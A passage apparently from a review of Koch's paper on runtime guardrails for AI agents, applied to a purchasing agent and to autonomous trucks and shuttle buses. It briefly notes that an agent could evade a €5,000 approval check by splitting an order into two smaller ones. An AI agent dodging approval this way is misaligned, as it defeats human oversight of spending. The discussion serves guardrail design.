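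A control is suitable for runtime if the system can observe everything relevant before it acts, the rule is precise, an interruption is tolerable, and finding the problem afterwards would be too late. Koch applies these criteria to an agent that buys goods for a company:

| Requirement | Suitable at runtime? | Main place for the control |
|---|---|---|
| Order only from approved suppliers | Yes | Restricted supplier directory, and a check before each order |
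| Get human approval above €5,000 | Yes | Check before each order |
| Use only the systems needed for buying | Mostly | Limited access rights, and a check on particular actions |
| Rank suppliers fairly and explain the ranking | No | Design of the ranking, audits and human review |
| Make every change traceable | Mostly | Logging at runtime, and later review |

Koch is right that a guardrail cannot enforce every rule. For example, no check can decide in a fraction of a second whether a ranking is fair. Koch also observes that runtime checks work best when the design has already restricted what the agent can do. An agent without access to the payroll system needs no safeguard to keep it from changing salaries.

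Even the precise rules need careful design. An agent could avoid the €5,000 limit by placing two orders of €3,000, each of which passes the check. Koch recognises the general problem and wants checks to consider the sequence of actions so far, but the paper's example checks each purchase against the threshold individually.

Koch's proposal resembles the IET's decision to divide safeguarding among several pillars, and it could have the same gaps. It guards against them better because every control has a seven-part written description: who acts, the kind of action, what it affects, the conditions, the decision, the evidence to keep and the accountable owner. If a team had to specify the evidence and the owner for the truck's speed cap, it would at least notice that nobody was responsible for retesting it. Koch offers the method as a design aid and has not yet tested it on real deployments.

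The criteria are least helpful for the hardest physical hazards. Preventing a truck from hitting somebody is urgent and the harm is irreversible, so both criteria favour a runtime check. But the truck may be unable to observe the person, which counts against a check. Koch's default for ambiguous, high-impact decisions is to ask a human, which is practical when a buyer can wait an hour for an answer but not when a truck is moving at 2 metres per second.

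In such cases, more of the safety has to come from the design. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus that would share its route with other vehicles and pedestrians. If the operator gives it a separate track instead, a much simpler guard is enough, because the bus no longer needs sophisticated AI to perceive its surroundings.
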